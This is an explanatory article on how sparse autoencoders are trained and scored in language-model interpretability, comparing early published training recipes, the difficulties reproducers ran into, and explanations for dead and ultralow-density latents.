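# Training choices behind sparse autoencoder results in interpretability

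## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its quality is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into pieces a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It spread quickly after the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, which split the activity of part of a one-layer language model into thousands of directions. One direction was active almost only on Arabic script, and another almost only on DNA sequences.

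Training an SAE requires many choices, such as the starting weights, how strongly to encourage sparsity, and what to do about hidden units that stop activating. Together these choices make up the training recipe.

### What goes into an SAE

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as vectors of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token has one vector that runs through the whole network, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then works on each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a wider set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to the width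 of the stream. An SAE trains on activations from one chosen site, commonly the residual stream, the MLP neurons or the MLP output. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a model whose residual stream had 128 dimensions.

Reading neurons one by one doesn't work well, mostly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that for representations of this sort, one could mix the coordinates together, undo the mixing in the weights that follow, and get an identical model.

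They explain the mixed neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features (roughly, concepts or properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare features seldom interfere, though, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference.

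*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three feature directions in a plane, at 120° to each other. If only one feature is active, the readouts along the other two directions are negative. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them, so recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no method could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

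The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results generalize. The case for SAEs doesn't depend entirely on this hypothesis. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) argues that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if it left out part of the model's computation.

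### The basic architecture and loss

Suppose an activation vector really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. An SAE is an attempt to find the set. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than its input, and its hidden units are its latents (many papers call them features or neurons). Each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active and how strongly, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it contributes to the output when it is. For an input x:

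f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The rows of E are the encoder vectors, and the columns of D are the decoder vectors. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so f is a list of latent activations that are all zero or above. The encoder bias b shifts each latent's threshold. The SAE subtracts the pre-encoder bias c before encoding and adds it back after decoding. The output x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

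Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to an L1 penalty, which is weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ. The penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents low, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. As a result, it penalizes large activations as well as numerous ones. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder vector. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1.

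More powerful algorithms exist for this kind of problem. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets (they used 8 billion activation vectors) and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use.

### A worked example

Consider a sparse autoencoder with two dimensions and three latents. Its decoder vectors are 120° apart, as in the example from Shi and colleagues: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, both biases are zero, and λ is 0.1. Input A contains the first feature at strength 2. Input B contains the first and second features, both at strength 2.

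| | Input | Before ReLU | Activations f | Reconstruction | Squared error | L1 term | Loss | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Average | | | | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The SAE reconstructs A perfectly. On B, the right two latents are active, but their directions have a negative dot product, so each reduces the other's activation from 2 to 1.

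Training can fix this by changing only the encoder. With e₁ = (1, 0.58) and e₂ = (0, 1.15), latent 1 gives 2 on both inputs, latent 2 gives 0 on A and 2 on B, and both reconstructions are exact. The average loss drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The difference between the encoder and decoder vectors removes the cross-talk. Bricken and colleagues saw differences with this effect in their trained SAEs, so they left the encoder and decoder weights independent.

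Even then the loss is not at its minimum. On A, it would fall slightly (from 0.2 to 0.1975) if latent 1 gave 1.95 instead of 2, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise. This is shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make SAEs underestimate how strongly latents are active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues show that a single-latent SAE trained with λ at 1 gives one half when the true value is 1.

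The example sums the squared error over the two coordinates, which matters for later comparisons. Averaging it instead would halve the error term for the same reconstruction, so λ = 0.1 would give sparsity twice as much weight relative to the error term.

### The scores

L0 is the average number of latents active per input, which is 1.5 in the example. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of SAE tests, recommends comparing language-model SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

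Normalized MSE measures reconstruction error. Raw squared error depends on the size of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error of a simple baseline, usually one that always predicts the mean activation. In the example, the mean input is (1.5, 0.87), at a squared distance of 1 from both A and B, so the baseline's error is 1. The original SAE has an average squared error of 0.5, so its normalized MSE is 0.5. With the repaired encoder, it is 0. Some papers report this number as the "fraction of variance unexplained". Others, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, subtract it from 1 and report explained variance.

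A small error can still damage the model if it falls in the wrong direction, so there is also a score based on the model's behaviour. Researchers run the language model, replace the activations at the chosen site with the SAE's reconstructions, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Loss recovered puts this on a scale:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

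Here "loss" is the language model's prediction loss, and "with zeros" means that zeros replace the activations. If a model has a loss of 3.0 normally, 5.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the SAE in place, loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/2.0, or 90%. A perfect SAE scores 100% and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The choice of baseline matters because zeroing a site the model relies on raises the loss so much that almost any other replacement scores well. Some groups therefore report the raw increase in loss (0.2 here) instead.

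None of these numbers means much alone, because an SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by using more latents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the SAE that got most of the analysis had 4,096 latents and recovered 79% of the loss. Another, with 131,072 latents and a low sparsity coefficient, recovered 94.5%. Researchers therefore compare two methods with a standard trade-off curve, training several SAEs of the same width for each method with different values of λ and plotting reconstruction against L0. A method scores better on this test if its curve shows better reconstruction at every L0.

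Much of the work in 2024 tried to move the curve by replacing the ReLU. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested TopK, a replacement they took from an earlier design. TopK keeps the k largest latent values on each input and sets the others to zero. Since k fixes L0, the loss needs no L1 penalty and there is no λ to tune.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) applied JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. This separates whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. The team used an approximate gradient at the jump so that they could penalize L0 directly instead of L1.

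### Why a latent that never fires gets no gradient

SAEs, like other neural networks, learn by gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of activation vectors and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats with a new batch. Bricken and colleagues took a million steps, with 8,192 vectors in each batch.

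How large should each step be? "Basically everyone uses Adam", writes Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, a set of practitioner's notes last updated in November 2025. Adam is an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced. For each weight it keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. In the form that *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) gives, the change to the weight is

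−γ · m / (√v + ε)

where γ is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √v, the overall size of the gradient hardly matters. A weight whose gradients are consistently tiny moves about as fast as one whose gradients are consistently large.

A gradient of exactly zero is different. ReLU has a slope of 1 above zero and a slope of 0 below it (at zero itself, the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives 0 as the common convention). For one input, the gradients for latent i work out as:

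- decoder vector: 2fᵢ(x̂ − x)
- encoder vector: (2dᵢ·(x̂ − x) + λ)(x − c) if the latent is active, and 0 if it is not

The encoder bias follows the same rule as the encoder vector. So when fᵢ is zero, every weight belonging to that latent has a gradient of zero, however bad the reconstruction is. This happens to latent 3 in the worked example on both A and B. Adam doesn't fix this, because scaling a zero gradient still gives zero. As m decays, the weights keep moving for a few steps and then stop. TopK has the same problem with a latent that never ranks among the top k.

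A silent latent can recover. The input (−1, −1.73) would make latent 3 fire at strength 2, and training would start updating it again. The pre-encoder bias, which all latents share, also keeps changing during training and may make a silent latent fire again. But if no input in the data activates the latent, it stays as it is and still takes up memory and computation. Researchers call a latent dead once it has not fired over some stated number of inputs. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, and other groups use other cut-offs. Several ordinary training settings affect how many latents die.

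### Tuning without ground truth

An SAE's features can't be checked against labels the way an image classifier's outputs can, because nobody knows which features a language model contains, or whether there is one correct list. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work but wrote that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory", so they combined several signals: reading latents by hand, counting how often each one fired, checking reconstruction error, and testing on toy models whose true features they had set themselves. Two years later, Karvonen and colleagues described much the same situation, in which researchers optimize sparsity and reconstruction because the labels they would prefer do not exist.

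Researchers typically change one setting, train again, and keep the change if the scores improve. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes progress on SAEs as a series of these small comparisons, with later work building on whichever variant scored best. This process is only as reliable as the scores, and there are reasons to doubt them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43%.

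Training choices matter more here because there is no known correct set of latents to check results against. If two training setups give similar scores but different latents, we can't tell from the scores which set is closer to what the model contains. Readers therefore need the training settings to reproduce a published set of latents, and they need the settings for both methods to judge whether a new one beat a fairly tuned old one.

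## What the first papers stated and what they left unclear

In September and October 2023, two groups reported that SAEs could find interpretable directions in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mostly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP neurons of their own one-layer model. Both groups used an approach from an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, but their training recipes had little in common.

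Tom Henighan and Chris Olah had already written in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) that SAEs were "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters" than classical methods for the same problem. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher picks before training, such as λ and the learning rate.

Most of what a reader would need to rebuild either SAE is in print, though often in an appendix:

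| Choice | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Main text: MLP neurons | Main text: mainly the residual stream |
| Number of latents | Main text: 1 to 256 times the input width | Appendix: 0.5 to 8 times the input width |
| Amount of data | Main text: 8 billion vectors | Appendix: 5–50 million vectors, 1–3 passes (one caption has 10 passes) |
| Batch size | Appendix: 8,192 | Missing from the training appendix |
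| Starting weights | Appendix: PyTorch's default | Missing from the training appendix |
| Encoder and decoder | Main text: separate (untied) | Main text: shared (tied) |
| Biases | Main text: encoder bias and pre-encoder bias | Main text: encoder bias only |
| Reconstruction error | Ambiguous: a sum in the formula, a mean in the text | Main text: a sum in the formula |
| λ | Linked table, varies by run | Figure captions, for example 0.00086 |
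| Learning rate | Appendix: describes a sweep, without the value chosen | Appendix: 0.001 |
| Dead latents | Main text in brief, appendix in full: resampling | Appendix: reports many at MLP sites |

### Data, and a recipe without measurements

Bricken and colleagues were most exact about their data. They ran the one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these 10 billion vectors so that every batch mixed many passages. They trained on about 8.2 billion of the vectors and used each only once, because they had found it important not to repeat data. They chose the Pile over Anthropic's internal dataset to make the experiments easier to reproduce.

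These instructions were hard to follow because ten billion vectors of 512 numbers take up about 10 terabytes, even at two bytes per number. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, didn't have that much storage. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he describes keeping a buffer of activations from 1.5 million short prompts, drawing shuffled batches from it, and refilling it when it was half empty.

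Nanda adds that the Anthropic authors advised him to keep tokens from the same prompt out of the same batch as far as possible. Their appendix describes this shuffling but doesn't measure how much it helps. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023), Arthur Conmy reports that, to his surprise, three SAEs trained without shuffling seemed better than his best shuffled ones. He didn't recommend dropping the step, and the evidence is weak because most of his runs saw only about 245 million tokens and he stopped many of them early.

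In their appendix, Bricken and colleagues write that they "do not provide rigorous ablation experiments", meaning runs that remove one modification at a time to measure its effect. They explain that they made the modifications at different stages of the project and that the modifications can interact. They rank them in rough order of importance and usually report the direction of an effect, but not its size. For example, resampling (periodically giving dead latents new weights) worked better than doing nothing, and lower learning rates gave lower loss if training ran long enough. A reader with a small budget can't tell from this which steps would be safe to skip.

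The final recipe took a lot of searching. In the contribution statement, the other authors say they find it hard to convey "just how much work" Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton put into algorithms and hyperparameters. They don't say how many settings the two tried or how much worse the next-best settings performed.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote a much shorter training appendix. It gives the dataset, optimizer, learning rate and amount of data, but not the batch size or starting weights. These omissions were less serious than they would have been in Anthropic's paper. A reader could look up a missing setting in the code, which the group linked on the first page, or try several values in a day, because one training run took under an hour on a single GPU.

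They also reported what didn't work. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with SAE reconstructions raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its prediction loss) from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47. At MLP sites beyond the early layers, so many latents died that there could be fewer live latents than neurons. The group concluded that its pipeline could not reliably learn a large set of directions there.

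### Tied and untied weights

Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix for both the encoder and decoder of the SAE, so each latent had one vector that both detected its feature and reconstructed it. They expected the directions for detection and reconstruction to be the same or nearly the same. Sharing the matrix also halved the memory the SAE needed and made it clear which vector to interpret.

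Because Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder matrices separate, training was able to reduce cross-talk, as in the earlier worked example. For instance, three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as text). These latents had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart.

The two groups' observations conflict less than their design choices do. Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tying the encoder and decoder matrices on the residual stream, but they saw some loss on MLP data, where separate matrices also kept more latents alive. Anthropic trained its SAEs only on MLP activations, so the site may explain part of the disagreement, although neither group published a side-by-side comparison.

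Nanda also trained untied SAEs on MLP activations. He found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. He too attributed the difference to interference between features. The measurement shows that an SAE learns different encoder and decoder directions when the weights are untied, but not that the resulting latents are more faithful to the model.

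Robert Huben, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, compared the two recipes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). In the comments, his colleague Aidan Ewart acknowledged that an untied encoder might usefully remove noise. But he warned against treating expressive power as the goal, because classical algorithms reconstruct better at the same sparsity but had worked less well for Anthropic.

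Huben leaned towards tied weights, partly because they make it simpler to reason about removing a latent. Suppose a latent fires at strength 5. If its encoder and decoder share one vector of length 1, subtracting five times that vector from the input brings the latent's readout to zero (ignoring biases). With separate vectors the readout may not reach zero, but it does whenever their dot product is 1, as for the repaired encoder in the worked example above. One commenter on Nanda's post noted that in Anthropic's plots the dot products of the more frequently active latents, which were mostly interpretable, cluster tightly around 1. Untied weights therefore seem to lose little of this simplicity.

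Huben thought the available measures of interpretability were too coarse to show whether tied or untied weights were better. At MLP sites, the evidence from 2023 favours untied weights, mainly because the group that preferred tying got more live latents with untied weights. The two papers did not settle the question for the residual stream.

### A sum or a mean

Bricken and colleagues print the standard loss formula given earlier, with the squared error summed over all 512 coordinates. Just below it, however, they describe the error as "a mean over each vector element" and the L1 penalty as a sum. The mean is the sum divided by 512, so the formula and the description give different losses.

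Suppose an input has a total squared error of 5.12, its latent activations sum to 10, and λ is 0.001. With the formula as printed, the loss is 5.12 + 0.01, and the penalty is about 0.2% of it. If the squared error is averaged over the input's 512 dimensions instead, the loss is 0.01 + 0.01, and the penalty is half of it. To get the same balance from the printed formula, λ would have to be 0.512.

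Whether the error is summed or averaged over coordinates changes what the SAE learns. If a latent works alone, has a decoder vector of length 1, and receives an input containing its feature at strength a, the loss with a summed error is lowest when the latent's activation is a − λ/2. With a mean over 512 coordinates, it is lowest at a − 256λ. If λ is 0.001, the latent falls short by 0.0005 with the sum and by 0.256 with the mean, so with the mean, the loss is lowest when the latent stays off for any feature weaker than 0.256. Adam doesn't cancel this difference, because its updates are largely unaffected by the scale of the whole loss, but averaging shrinks only the error term and not the sparsity penalty.

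The ambiguity doesn't affect Anthropic's own results, but it matters to anyone who copies a value of λ from the linked table. If that value was chosen for a mean, a reader who implements the formula as printed will apply a penalty 512 times too weak and get far too many active latents. The opposite mistake makes the penalty 512 times too strong, which kills latents. The description, rather than the printed formula, is probably correct, since people seldom add a note like that by accident.

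Competent readers interpreted the error term differently. Conmy averaged the error over the input dimension and listed this among his departures from Anthropic's recipe, so he apparently read the original as a sum. Shehper (2024), in the code repository *sparse dictionary learning*, wrote a reproduction at Anthropic's model size that averages the error in the training loss but sums it in the part of the same file that chooses inputs for resampling.

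The appropriate value of λ also depends on whether the code averages the penalty over the batch. Older notes in Shehper's repository give the best λ as 0.0000003, far below Anthropic's values, with the comment "I do not know why this is the case." The later training run used 0.001. The earlier value may have been so low because the older code summed the penalty over the batch without dividing by the batch size, though the repository doesn't confirm this. Multiplying 0.0000003 by a batch size of 8,192 gives about 0.0025, close to the current code's default of 0.003.

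Cunningham and colleagues give a loss of the same form and don't mention averaging, so their λ of 0.00086 is also hard to interpret without checking the code.

### The gaps that reproducers met

The published recipe was good enough to produce interpretable latents. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on an existing one-layer model, set aside the latents that almost never fired, and found that six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable. Shehper followed Anthropic's appendix more closely, training a new transformer with the same dimensions and an SAE with 4,096 latents. About 93% of the latents stayed alive, and 5% of those were ultralow-density latents, which fire on a tiny fraction of inputs and are usually uninterpretable. By Nanda's account, the SAE that Anthropic analysed most had 4% dead and 7% ultralow-density latents. Shehper's SAE had similar percentages despite using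 half as much data and a different text collection, but that doesn't mean the two SAEs learned the same latents.

Shehper had to search for good values of λ and the learning rate. Anthropic had published its λ values, but a value tuned for one set of activations may not suit another, and uncertainty about the loss made copying them riskier. Nanda's first few SAEs failed because λ was too high, which left almost every latent dead. He doesn't say how he chose that value.

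An unsuitable λ can also do damage that is harder to notice. Cunningham and colleagues found that sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly as λ changed, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 does have a correct value. They find that the SAE mixes correlated features when L0 is too low, because this improves reconstruction, and that it finds degenerate solutions that also mix features when L0 is too high. A smooth tradeoff can't rule out such mixing, because it shows how well the SAE reconstructs, not which directions it uses.

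People reproducing the work were advised to lower the learning rate and train longer, but the paragraph containing this advice gave no starting value. Conmy says Anthropic used a rate of 0.001 but doesn't cite a passage, while Shehper settled on 0.0003 after a search. Conmy's post also says Anthropic used 20 billion training tokens, but Anthropic's paper reports 8 billion, so the post's second-hand figures need some caution.

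The wording on decoder vectors caused a different problem. Bricken and colleagues say they first reset every decoder vector to length 1 after each step, then found it better to remove the part of the gradient that points along the vector "instead". A reader could take this to mean the resets are unnecessary. Nanda removed that part of the gradient but didn't reset the lengths, and later listed the omission as a bug that might have affected his other results.

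The paper didn't describe its transformer fully enough for anyone outside Anthropic to rebuild it exactly and train on the same activations. Huben had to assume a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens to estimate the transformer's size at about 13 million parameters. Nanda used a model with 2,048 MLP neurons and a different activation function. When he found that about 60% of his latents were ultralow-density, he couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

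He himself suspected his resampling step, which gave dead latents fresh random weights instead of following Anthropic's more complicated procedure. Anthropic had published that procedure in six numbered steps, but he had skipped it to save effort. Shehper's code similarly leaves the pre-encoder bias at PyTorch's default starting value, although Bricken and colleagues specify the geometric median of the data.

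## Why latents stop firing

The missing gradient explains why dead latents tend to stay dead, but not why so many die. Researchers have proposed several causes since 2023, and the more recent work shows that in some models most latents are dead before training starts.

### The sparsity penalty

The oldest explanation is that the L1 penalty pushes latents down before they become useful. By the gradients given earlier, a training step favours a higher activation for latent i only if

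2dᵢ·(x − x̂) > λ

In other words, the decoder vector has to point far enough towards the part of the input that the SAE is still missing. A new latent's decoder vector is random, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any other. With 512 dimensions and a missing part of length 1, the left side is typically about 0.09 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The penalty pushes the latent's activation down every time it fires. Training also turns the decoder vector towards whatever is missing on those inputs, so the outcome depends on whether it finds a useful direction before the latent stops firing.

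A strong enough penalty can kill most of an SAE's latents this way. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Simon, Adams and Zou trained ReLU SAEs on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, starting with no dead latents. With λ at 0.1, about 80% of the latents died during training.

Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training runs. The choice of optimizer also affected how many latents died. TopK SAEs have dead latents too, even though they don't use an L1 penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

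### The ultralow-density cluster

Many latents in the 2023 SAEs almost never fired. In one SAE from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a histogram of firing rates had one peak near 1 in 100,000 tokens and another near 1 in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the rarer group, which they called the ultralow density cluster, was an artifact of SAE training and not something in the transformer. They also noticed that more of these latents stopped firing altogether with longer training.

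Nanda's 2023 replication found that the latents in the cluster had nearly identical encoder vectors, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. The decoder vectors had no such pattern. A second SAE, trained on the same model from a different random seed, had almost the same shared encoder direction (similarity 0.96). Nanda took this agreement as a hint that the direction reflected something real, but he couldn't find a meaning for it. When he trained an SAE whose weights had to stay at right angles to it, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

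A commenter on his post suggested that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the less often it fires, the more slowly it dies. If one encoder direction makes a latent fire as rarely as possible, all the dying latents will drift towards it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) offered a more specific explanation, as a preliminary result. The latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on a few transformer neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Useful latents put similar weight on those neurons, but also put weight on others. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan proposed that the rare latents had never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, the gradient pushed its activation down and its weights on the other neurons shrank towards zero.

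The pre-encoder bias explains why the remaining weights line up. Suppose a neuron is close to 0 on nearly every token and the bias subtracts 0.1 from it. The encoder then receives about −0.1 from that neuron almost every time. A weight of 3 on it adds about −0.3 to the latent's pre-activation (its value before the ReLU), just as lowering the latent's own bias by 0.3 would. Each update that lowers the pre-activation therefore raises this weight as well as lowering the latent's bias. This happens for every dying latent. The same neurons are weakly active for any two SAEs trained on the same transformer, so their dying latents end up with similar directions.

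On this account, Bricken's team and Nanda were each partly right, because the shared direction depends on the transformer's neurons but the latents that share it are a by-product of training. The shared direction would also be a symptom, and Anthropic concluded that the underlying problem was still the L1 penalty making latents stop firing too early.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

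The penalty doesn't explain why the same training settings leave many dead latents on one model and few on another. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

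Most of the latents were dead at initialization. The group had initially thought that unusually large activations distorted the gradients and gradually ruined training.

To see why, let μ be the mean activation vector at the chosen site. Both biases start at zero in this analysis, so the pre-activation of latent i splits into two parts:

eᵢ·x = eᵢ·μ + eᵢ·(x − μ)

A latent's pre-activation is the sum of a shift, which is the same for every input, and a signal, which varies with the input. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a shift of +10 and fires on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10, and its signal, usually around 1 in size, won't bring the sum above zero.

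Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. The share of dead latents at the start then follows in four steps:

1. Each encoder vector starts as a random vector of length 1. In d dimensions, the shifts of different latents therefore follow a roughly normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d.
2. A typical latent's signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
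3. The latent counts as dead if the largest signal in N test inputs can't cancel its shift. For normally distributed signals, the largest is about C standard deviations above the mean, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26.
4. So a latent is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts turns this threshold into −C/γ, and d cancels out.

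The result is

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE a latent must also rank among the top k of n latents on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts almost entirely decide the ranking, and nearly the same k latents win every time. The bar is then about tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations of the shift distribution, which gives

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(tₖ − C/γ)

For the group's usual SAE, with 8,192 latents and k = 64, tₖ is 2.42. The formulas give these values:

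| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | about 3% (the approximation is loose below γ = 3) |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

At most 50% of ReLU latents can start dead, because half of all random encoder vectors have a positive shift. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and its SAE does start with about 98% of its latents dead.

On synthetic data, where the group could set γ directly, death rose steadily with γ, and the ReLU formula matched the results closely. Varying γ through the mean or through the spread gave the same curves, so death depends on their ratio. The group also measured 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialization was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

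These correlations depend on how γ is measured. The group first rescaled every token's activation vector to a common size, because a few very large tokens inflate σ and hide the offset. Without that step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61. The ReLU formula overestimates how many latents die when signals have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, not 4.26, so some inputs activated latents that the formula predicts to be dead.

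### Subtracting the mean

If the shift causes dead latents, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues removed it by starting the pre-encoder bias at the centre of the data instead of at zero. Before training, this cut the share of dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the new starting point made little difference after training, as their low γ would suggest.

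The extra live latents were useful. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, meaning that at least one latent detected each of them well. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73. On synthetic data with known features, centring raised the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent from 0.38 to 0.97.

The choice of centre can greatly affect how many latents are dead at the start. In 15 of the 19 models, the arithmetic mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) nearly coincided. In the other four, a few extreme tokens pulled the mean away from the typical token. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 89% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median.

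The geometric median is also the starting value that Bricken and colleagues specified for the pre-encoder bias in their appendix, but Shehper's code left it out. Bricken's team added the bias because their SAEs failed without it on toy problems whose data had an offset, and they didn't connect it with dead latents. Starting the bias at the geometric median helps prevent a cause of dead latents that was only explained three years later. It is unclear how much the omission affected Shehper's results, because his SAE was trained on MLP neurons and Simon and colleagues studied mainly the residual stream.

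### Why training is slow to repair the offset

The pre-encoder bias is a learned parameter, so training could in principle find the mean. Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. Latents that passed the ReLU but were not selected by TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the selected latents shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations recovered only as the bias moved towards the mean, and never recovered when the group froze the bias.

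When γ was 5 or less, the bias moved about 99% of the way to the mean in 200,000 steps. When γ was 30 or more, it had moved only 50–70% of the way after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

Part of the reason is scale. Adam moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. A small change to an encoder weight has a large effect when it multiplies a large input, but the same change to the bias has only a small effect. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest the group tried on real models, 100,000 steps can move a bias coordinate by about 100. AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000, and after 100,000 steps the bias had learned less than 0.3% of it.

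The live latents also slow the bias's movement toward the mean. Those that fire on every input soon learn to reconstruct the mean themselves, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When the group froze everything else, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training at the same γ of 20, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

Some other latents die during recovery, falling below zero as the always-on latents shrink and free places in the top k. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the TopK recoveries. AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, prevented many of the new deaths but did not speed up the bias.

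### Activations that use few directions

Centring (subtracting the mean) failed on one model in the main comparison, the genomic model Evo1. It reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. In Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal components (directions ordered by how much the data varies along them) held 99% of the variance. Latents that line up with those few directions have the largest pre-activations on nearly every input, so the others never reach the top k.

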